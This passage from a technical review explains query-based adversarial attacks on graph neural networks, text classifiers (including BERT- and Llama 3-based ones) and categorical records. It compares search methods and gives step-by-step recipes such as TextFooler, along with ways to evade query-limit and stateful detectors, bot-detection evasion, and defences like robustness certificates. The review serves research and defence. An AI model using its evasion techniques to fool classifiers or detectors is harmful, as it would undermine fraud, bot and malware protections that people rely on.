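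We can't rank the methods from this table. Changing the class of one node is a different task from lowering accuracy on 281 nodes with a shared budget, and GRABNEL's result depends partly on its large budget. The bandit attack and DFDA are the closest match, since both flipped edges at single Cora nodes and tried a budget of five. But the bandit attack targeted only nodes that the model had classified correctly, and it didn't retrain the model afterwards.

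Wang and colleagues compared their attack with ZOO, which they say needs 2N queries for each gradient estimate, or 5,416 on Cora. ZOO couldn't complete one estimate within the bandit attack's limit of 50 queries, and it would need 270,800 queries to run for 50 rounds. They don't say which of these limits they applied to ZOO. In either case, estimating a full gradient is a different method from comparing the losses of a few whole flips.

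A variant of GRABNEL comes closest to the missing comparison. Wan and colleagues removed the regression, leaving a greedy loss-difference attack that tested a random sample of flips and kept the one that raised the loss most before choosing the next. They call it "a very strong baseline" for final success on some tasks, but found that the full version needed fewer queries and often fewer flips. On those tasks, predicting losses seems to have improved efficiency more than the final success rate. They ran this test on graph classifiers, so we don't know whether this holds for attacks on individual nodes.

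A similar test against EvA would be easy to run. If CoraML's test nodes have the average number of edges, a 5 per cent budget allows about 80 flips. With EvA's 512,000 evaluations, a greedy attack could test about 6,400 random candidates before each flip, and each set would almost certainly include at least one of the best 0.1 per cent of candidates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA with gradient attacks and an earlier genetic search but not with this method, so we know that EvA beat PR-BCD but not whether it would also beat loss differences.

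## Does the method work for words and categories?

Loss differences also work for words and categories, and are a standard tool for attacking text classifiers. A sentence has far fewer words than a graph has pairs of nodes, so an attacker can sometimes test every change. But each word has many possible replacements, and most would change the sentence's meaning.

### From two values to many

An edge has one possible change. An element that can take K values has K − 1, each with its own loss difference. For replacing value a with value b at position i, it is

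D(i, a→b) = L(input with b at position i) − L(input with a at position i)

Comparing the loss before and after swapping one value for another doesn't require the values to have an order, but a finite difference does. An attacker could number the words "good", "dull" and "odd" as 1, 2 and 3 and calculate the slope of the loss between them, but a different numbering would give a different slope.

Gradient methods instead represent each element by K entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Replacing a with b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, an attack that mainly changes single characters, predict the effect as

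∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One backward pass gives this prediction for every position and every value. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring all the loss differences would take 13,801 queries.

As with edges, the prediction uses only the slope at the start of the change. A word classifier turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and replacing a word swaps one embedding for another. The earlier limit on the gradient's error, β/2, is therefore multiplied by the squared distance between the two embeddings. This distance varies, so the gradient is more reliable for some replacements than for others. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that even synonyms may not have close embeddings.

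*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared the loss increases predicted by gradients with the true increases on a translation model. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the predictions varied less than the true increases. Each comparison involved a whole sentence with a change in every word, so the correlation doesn't directly measure how well gradients rank the possible changes within one sentence.

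### Ranking words before replacing them

Suppose a text has 20 words, each with 50 possible substitutes. Testing all 1,000 replacements takes 1,001 queries, including one for the original text. A greedy attack that retests the remaining words after each replacement takes 2,851 queries to replace three words.

Most attackers save queries by working in two stages. They delete or mask each word to see which matter most, then try substitutes only for the top words. Ranking 20 words and trying 50 substitutes for each of the top three takes 1 + 20 + 150 = 171 queries, including one for the original text.

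A well-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the correct class's score falls. If the label changes, add the rise in the new class's score.
2. Rank the words by this result, leaving out common words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, find up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Remove any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
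4. Query the model with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the label, use the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct class's score most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next word.

Step 4 uses loss differences, where the attacker's loss is the negative of the correct class's score. The main target was a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent with an average of 166 queries. Reviews averaging 215 words took 1,134 queries.

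### Why deleting a word can mislead

Deleting a word and replacing it are different changes. The loss difference for a replacement is the sum of two effects:

D(a→b) = [L(a deleted) − L(original)] + [L(b inserted) − L(a deleted)]

The ranking measures only the effect of the deletion, so it can mislead. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "a good film with a strange ending" a 0.80 probability of being positive. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

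| Word | Probability after deletion | Rise in loss from deletion | Best substitute | Probability with substitute | Rise in loss from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.55 | +0.25 | fine | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| strange | 0.85 | −0.05 | weird | 0.58 | +0.22 |

Deletion ranks "good" first, but replacing "strange" does far more damage. This can easily happen when substitutes must preserve the meaning. "Fine" pushes the prediction in much the same direction as "good", so substituting it undoes most of the effect of deleting "good". The attacker needs a word whose synonyms change the prediction, and deleting the word doesn't test for that.

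In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured how much the search method matters by changing it while keeping the permitted substitutes fixed. The table shows their results for a BERT classifier on 500 short film reviews. HowNet and WordNet, two databases of word meanings, supplied the substitutes.

| Search | HowNet, success | Queries | WordNet, success | Queries |
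|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 48.8% | 49 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Words ranked by masking and best substitute (PWWS) | 73.6% | 205 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy, testing every replacement | 78.6% | 214 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, keeping the best eight texts | 81.2% | 632 | 65.8% | 303 |

PWWS multiplies the effect of masking a word by the gain from its best substitute, so it has to test every substitute. With HowNet, this scoring raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over deletion alone. The full greedy attack succeeded even more often and needed hardly any more queries than PWWS, so on short texts an attacker has little reason to rely on deletion scores unless queries are very limited.

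Deletion scores were much more useful on the longer Yelp reviews. With HowNet, ranking by deletion achieved 91.9 per cent success, compared with 72.3 per cent for random order. It used 364 queries, while the greedy attack used 3,668 to reach 93.2 per cent.

Jin and colleagues found a much larger benefit from ranking words in short reviews. The classifier's accuracy after the attack was 11.5 per cent with ranking and 68.3 per cent when they chose words at random. But they limited the random version to the share of words that TextFooler changed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let theirs continue through the whole text. On short texts, ranking seems to help mainly by finding useful words early.

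### Measured losses against gradients

Lei and colleagues compared measured losses with gradients on the same classifier with the same substitutes, which is close to the test that is missing for graphs. The table shows success rates against a convolutional network, an older type of text classifier, when the attacker could replace up to 20 per cent of the words.

| Data | Gradient only | Measured loss, one word at a time | Gradient to choose words, measured loss to choose substitutes |
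|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Choosing replacements by measured loss worked far better than choosing them by gradients alone, but took about seven times as long. As Lei and colleagues describe it, the gradient method chooses all the replacements using gradients computed at the original text. It may have done worse partly because it never recomputed those gradients as the text changed.

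The combined method did best and took a fifth to a third as long as measuring one word at a time. In each round, it picks the five words with the steepest slopes and tests combinations of their substitutes. Lei and colleagues suggest that noise explains part of its lead. Their classifier randomly switched off 5 per cent of its units during prediction, so variation between queries could hide the effect of a single replacement. The joint effect of five replacements is easier to detect. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score would be a fairer test of single loss differences.

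They also proved that the attacker's gains are submodular for two simplified types of classifier, so the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy attacks would apply to both. One is a convolutional network that reads the text in non-overlapping windows and has no negative weights in its output layer. The other is a recurrent network (which reads words in sequence) with only one hidden unit. The classifiers in their experiments fit neither description. The recurrent one, for example, had 512 hidden units.

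The guarantee also assumes that the attacker chooses the best combination of substitutes for a set of words. For three words with 50 substitutes each, that means comparing 132,651 combinations, including those that leave some words unchanged. A typical greedy attack chooses a substitute for one word before moving to the next, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Learning which words matter

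Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, object that two-stage attacks fix the order of words in advance and change each word at most once. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation, like GRABNEL on graphs, to predict the loss of an untested text from the losses of similar texts. It measures the similarity of two texts as

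similarity = Π exp(−1/β_i), over all positions i where the texts differ

This formula depends only on whether two words are the same, so the K values need no order. The attack learns each β_i from its queries. If β_i is 0.5, changing word i reduces the similarity to 0.14, so the attack treats the word as important. If β_i is 10, the similarity is still 0.90.

The attack divides long texts into blocks to keep the calculations manageable. It first ranks the blocks by how much deleting each one changes the loss, then re-ranks them using the learned values of β_i. Once it has fooled the model, it uses further queries to look for a text that still fools the model with fewer changed words.

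The next table compares the attack with two-stage methods that used the same substitutes. The text classifiers were built on BERT, and the protein classifier was a recurrent network.

| Data | Two-stage attack | Success | Queries | Success, Bayesian attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items | TextFooler | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| Short news items | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
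| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 99.1% | 712 | 99.6% | 339 |
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 97.6% | 1,672 | 99.6% | 449 |
| Proteins | TextFooler | 83.8% | 619 | 99.8% | 285 |

The query counts include failed attacks, which tend to take more queries, but fewer failures don't fully explain why the Bayesian attack needs fewer queries than PWWS. On the news items where both attacks succeeded, PWWS needed 311 queries and the Bayesian attack 154. Lee and colleagues did not include a greedy attack that retests every substitute, so part of the gain in success rate may come from abandoning a fixed word order.

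### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to use fewer queries in the ranking stage by deleting groups of words. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) repeatedly splits the text in half and keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more. In a text of 215 words, this finds one word in about 16 queries instead of 215.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tested BinarySelect on long film reviews and found that its saving in queries did not last through the whole attack. It needed more queries than word-by-word deletion against all six classifiers, including one built on Llama 3. They explain that discarding half the text at each step can miss important words, and that a poor choice of word leads to more replacement attempts.

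Their own method finds the most influential sentence first and then tests the words in it. Against one smaller classifier, it needed 362 queries, compared with 425 for word-by-word deletion and 484 for BinarySelect, and all three had success rates of 98 or 99 per cent. They illustrate their headline reduction of up to 25.82 per cent with the fall from 484 to 362, but the reduction relative to word-by-word deletion is only 15 per cent. Against Llama 3, the same version needed 454 queries, more than the 430 for word-by-word deletion. Ranking accounts for only about half of the queries on texts of this length, which limits how much a better ranking method can reduce the total.

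Using more queries for the search can still make an attack much stronger. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic search reduced one convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent with about 92 queries. BAE, a two-stage attack that uses BERT to suggest substitutes, reduced it to 27.6 per cent with 59. The genetic search also changed 21 per cent of the words, compared with 13 per cent for BAE, which may partly explain its advantage.

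In the same comparison, A2T, which ranks words by gradient, left accuracy at 44.3 per cent but used only 16 queries. In *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, a version of A2T was more successful than four black-box attacks on both datasets. So neither way of ranking words is always better. *PivotAttack* (2026), which targets classifiers that return only labels, compares its method with seven earlier attacks under a query limit.

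### The meaning has to survive

The choice of permitted substitutes can matter more than the choice of search method. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, the greedy attack succeeded on 78.6 per cent of short reviews with HowNet, 59.4 per cent with WordNet and 20.6 per cent with a stricter set based on embeddings. Ebrahimi and colleagues limit substitutes because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the label. Under strict rules, they found successful changes of one or two words for only 2 per cent of the reviews that their classifier had labelled correctly.

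Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered film reviews. The labels matched those of the original reviews 92 per cent of the time, but some substitutions were clearly wrong, such as changing "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large share of the substitutes from four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and that filtering by similarity score doesn't reliably remove them. Published success rates therefore probably overstate how often these attacks fool a classifier without changing the meaning.

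### Categorical records

A categorical record, such as a loan application, has fields with a fixed list of possible values. If it has 10 fields with six values each, there are only 50 single changes, and an attacker can measure them all with 51 queries. With 1,000 fields of 100 values each, there are 99,000 single changes, and a full greedy attack takes far more queries.

An attacker can try fewer replacements by working in two stages, as with text. A field can't always be left empty, so *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) ranks elements by the effect of replacing each with a fixed reference value, then tries other values for those that matter most. The ranking depends on the reference value, because replacing a field that already has that value has no effect.

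*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) argues that greedy search takes too much computation for large records, so it uses a bandit search and picks out the most sensitive fields in each round. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that greedy search usually finds weak attacks. It gives each field a probability distribution over its values, so an attacker can adjust the probabilities using gradients. As with edges, the slope at an actual record is an exact loss difference. When probability moves from a field's current value to another, the slope of the expected loss equals the change in loss from replacing the first value with the second.

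Just as changes to a text must preserve its meaning, changes to a record must be ones that the person it describes could make. A loan applicant may be able to state a different purpose for the loan but can't change their place of birth. *Boundary on the Table* therefore allows the attacker to keep some categorical fields fixed and to limit how many others change.

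## Could it be used on a deployed system, and what hinders it?

An attacker could use loss differences against some deployed systems, mainly services that classify a graph the customer submits. On a live social or payment network, each test requires changing real links, which is slow and easy to notice. None of the graph experiments described so far ran on a live network or a commercial service, so the evidence on the obstacles is mostly indirect.

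### What one query requires

The easiest target is a service such as a malware scanner that turns a submitted program into a graph and classifies it. The attacker can alter the program and resubmit it as often as the service allows. Mu and colleagues assume this kind of access, with a charge for each query, and GRABNEL also needs it to attack graph classifiers. But the altered graph must still correspond to a working program. None of Mu and colleagues' three datasets contains programs, so their success rates don't show how often an attack could meet this condition.

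On a live social network, an attacker measures the loss difference for a friendship by adding the friend, waiting for the model to score the account again, and then removing the friend. The other person may have to accept the request first. In a payment network, the attacker can't undo a payment, and sending the money back adds another transaction to the graph.

The bandit attack, DFDA and EvA all assume that the model will score any altered version of the network on request. DFDA used about 300 queries per target, each with a different set of five flips. On a live network, moving from one set to the next could mean undoing five flips and making five others, which adds up to almost 3,000 changes per target. At 50 changes a day, that would take two months. Meanwhile, other users would change their links and the owner might update the model, so a difference in loss could reflect those changes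 as well as the attacker's flips.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, describe this situation for social bots, automated accounts that imitate people. A bot operator controls only a few accounts and can't see the whole network. Making many queries risks suspension, which may be the only feedback the operator gets, so the operator can lose an account in learning that a change failed. Their attack creates new accounts by slightly altering data from existing ones, then uses reinforcement learning to choose which links to add. They tested it on bot-detection datasets, where no real account was at risk.

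A surrogate avoids these risks. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a surrogate on public account data and links, then adds a single fake account next to the one they want to hide, so that both escape detection.

In poisoning, the attacker normally sees no loss until the owner retrains the model, so G-FairAttack and Metattack use a surrogate model to select flips. Ngo and colleagues tested surrogate-based attacks before and after retraining the victim on the altered graph. On Citeseer, with one change per target, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 28.1 per cent of targets before retraining and 36.4 per cent after. For PR-BCD, the figures were 34.5 and 34.3 per cent. Poisoning can therefore work even if the attacker never sees the victim's loss.

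### Returning less information

The boundary search by Mu and colleagues needs only labels, so it works even if a service hides its scores. Labels may also be enough to copy the model. *Dagger* (2026) presents an attack that trains a copy of a GNN from its labels, with a query limit of 5 per cent of the victim's training graph. The attacker could then test flips on the copy without querying the service again. However, a copy that agrees with the original on most labels may still respond differently to flips.

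Rounding the scores is a milder restriction. It hides small loss differences, but an attacker can make some of them visible by first moving the score close to a rounding threshold. Suppose a service rounds to one decimal and the exact score is 0.68. A flip that lowers it by 0.01 leaves the rounded score at 0.7. If other flips first lower the exact score to 0.655, and this flip still lowers it by 0.01, the rounded score drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

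If the system adds noise to its scores, the attacker has to repeat queries to average it out. Measuring the effect of a whole edge flip usually takes far fewer repeats than measuring one of ZOO's tiny steps, so noise that stops an attack on an image classifier may be too weak to protect a graph.

Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker average out the noise if the service always adds the same noise to the same input. But if the model is a GCN that classifies nodes, the attacker can get new noise by flipping edges that are too far from the target to affect its score. Noise that never changes the predicted label has no effect on label-only attacks, and stronger noise gives honest customers wrong answers.

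### Detecting and limiting queries

Measuring a loss difference takes two nearly identical queries, and a greedy attack may submit millions. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes this similarity as an inherent weakness of query-based attacks. Stateful detection exploits it by keeping a record of past queries and looking for suspicious patterns. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three versions:

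- One converts each query into a short list of numbers and looks for similar lists from the same account.
- Blacklight computes fingerprints from overlapping sections of each query and looks for matches. Some label-only attacks can evade it.
- Boundary detection flags accounts that submit many inputs whose top two classes have nearly equal scores. By the time an attacker can submit such inputs, the attack may be close to success.

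Similar queries can also be harmless, such as a series of stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that attackers can adjust the direction and size of their changes to keep the similarity below the detector's threshold.

This evidence comes mainly from images, and only part of it applies to graphs. A graph attacker can't adjust the size of a flip, but can disguise a query by renumbering the nodes. This rearranges the adjacency matrix without changing the GNN's prediction for any node, so fingerprints of the matrix might no longer match. The detector would have to use a description that doesn't depend on the numbering, such as the counts of local patterns that GRABNEL uses. The attacker can also add irrelevant flips to each test query, because only the final graph has to stay within the budget.

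False alarms would remain a problem too, since a chemist comparing variants of a molecule also submits many similar graphs. On a live network, consecutive versions of the graph are always similar, so the owner would do better to look for accounts that repeatedly make and remove links.

A limit on queries would have to be very low to stop the strongest attacks. DFDA succeeded on 68 per cent of its Cora targets with about 30 queries, and honest customers may need more than that. An attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts. Still, a strict limit would force attackers to rely more on surrogates, which can be a handicap. *GRAPHTEXTACK* reports that querying the target directly was more effective and took less computation than using a surrogate.

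### Why hiding the gradient isn't enough

Some defences make a model's gradient useless to an attacker without making its predictions much harder to change. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that such defences can give a false sense of security. If the model rounds the earlier node's margin, an average of 1.0, to one decimal, the slope becomes zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives an attacker no useful information. But deleting neighbour a still lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.5, and an attacker can detect this by comparing losses.

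A defence can stop both kinds of attack by reducing the effect of the flips themselves. One approach gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, where attacks tend to concentrate, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. Attackers can adapt to this too. The copied features in the node-injection attack by Liu and colleagues also make the new edges look normal to such a defence.

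Loss differences can also help defenders check whether a defence only hides gradients. Ngo and colleagues compared PR-BCD attacks prepared on a surrogate with attacks prepared on the defended model and reported only marginal differences. But both attacks use gradients, so a defence that hides gradients could weaken the attack prepared on the defended model and look stronger than it is. Measuring how each whole edge flip changes the defended model's loss would avoid this problem.

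### Certificates for edge flips

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a given number of flips can change a prediction. It covers every search method, including loss differences. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, obtain such certificates for any GNN by randomised smoothing:

1. Make many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing edge with probability p₊.
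2. Run the GNN on every copy and count the predicted labels as votes.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

The proof uses the fact that the original and attacked graphs can produce the same random copies, though with different probabilities. Suppose p₋ is 0.6, p₊ is 0.2 and the attacker adds one edge.

| Starting graph | Copies without that edge | Copies with that edge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% |
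| Attacked | 60% | 40% |

Suppose also that the correct label gets 90 per cent of the votes on the original graph. We don't know which copies those votes come from, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which as many as possible come from the copies that the attack makes rarer. All the copies without the edge then vote for the correct label, along with half of the copies with it (80 + 10 = 90). After the attack, these copies make up 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the total, so the correct label still wins.

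All other edges have the same probabilities in both cases and cancel out, so the result is the same for any GNN, graph size and added edge. For several added edges, the proof groups the copies by how many of those edges they contain. In this example, 90 per cent of the votes is enough to guarantee the prediction against eight added edges, while 20 added edges would require about 98 per cent.

The two probabilities have to differ because most graphs have few edges. On CoraML, adding each missing edge with a probability of 1 per cent would give each node an average of about 28 random edges, compared with six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues found added edges the hardest to certify against, since a few new neighbours can outweigh the real ones.

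Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, use a probability of 20 per cent but clean each copy before running the GNN on it. They remove edges between nodes with dissimilar features and add edges between very similar ones. They also discard votes in which the GNN had low confidence. The table shows accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy, the percentage of nodes guaranteed to be classified correctly even if an attacker adds up to 20 edges.

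| Dataset | Plain smoothing, no attack | Plain smoothing, certified | AuditVotes, no attack | AuditVotes, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 14.7% | 14.7% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| CoraML | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| PubMed | out of memory | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Protecting against additions still lowers accuracy. With settings designed for deletions, AuditVotes classified 81.1 per cent of CoraML nodes correctly without an attack, about six points more than with the settings in the table. Its certified accuracy against 20 deletions was 66.7 per cent. The method must also run the GNN on 10,000 copies, which took almost ten minutes for CoraML. Because these copies are a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

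On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy equals accuracy without an attack, which suggests that the original edges have little influence on these predictions. A model that ignored edges would have a perfect guarantee against edge flips, so the benefit of AuditVotes depends on how much more accurate it is than a model that uses only features. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning step helps less when the features are missing or uninformative.

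AGNNCert, another method they tested, avoids random sampling. It divides the edges into groups and classifies each node once with each group, counting each result as a vote. A flip affects only one group, so it can change only one vote per node and reduce the winning class's lead by at most two. With 100 groups, a lead of more than 60 votes is safe against 30 flips. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, accuracy was 84.2 per cent without an attack and certified accuracy against 30 flips was 83.0 per cent.

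A guarantee against 20 or 30 flips covers the budgets of five to eight flips that DFDA used on single nodes, but not the roughly 80 flips that EvA could make on CoraML with a 5 per cent budget. EvA can also attack the certificates by looking for flips that reduce the number of nodes a defender can certify.

These certificates apply to evasion. For poisoning, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) claims to give the first effective guarantees for node classification that cover both false labels and altered edges in the training data.

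### How realistic are the experiments?

Many experiments let the attacker flip any edge. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* argues that real attackers may not have this freedom, so robustness matters most in fields with active opponents and is a more theoretical concern elsewhere. Fraud and bot detection have such opponents. Citation networks, which many of the experiments use, are a less convincing case because an attacker can't easily change the references in published papers.

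Some researchers have responded by restricting their attacks. Yang and colleagues limit how many links each type of bot can add, and Lan and Yuan leave existing accounts unchanged and add a single new one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also test a version of EvA that stops any node's number of neighbours from growing by more than half. But *GRAPHTEXTACK* acknowledges that even adding nodes is not always possible.

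Others defend unrestricted attacks as worst-case tests. Lai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole model, because a guarantee should hold against the strongest opponent. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that worst-case errors matter in safety-critical uses even when an attack is unlikely.

After more than 453,000 experiments, Ngo and colleagues concluded that the choice of target nodes and the victim model's training can completely distort comparisons between attacks. Many papers choose 10 nodes with the highest margins, 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. This may leave out most nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack.

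In the earlier averaging example, adding neighbour c lowered the margin by 0.35 when the average had three members. With 100 members and the same margin, it would lower it by only 0.014. If the scores were noisy, the attacker would need about 640 times as many repeated queries to measure the smaller effect equally well from loss differences. Success rates from poorly connected nodes may therefore greatly overstate the threat to well-connected accounts.
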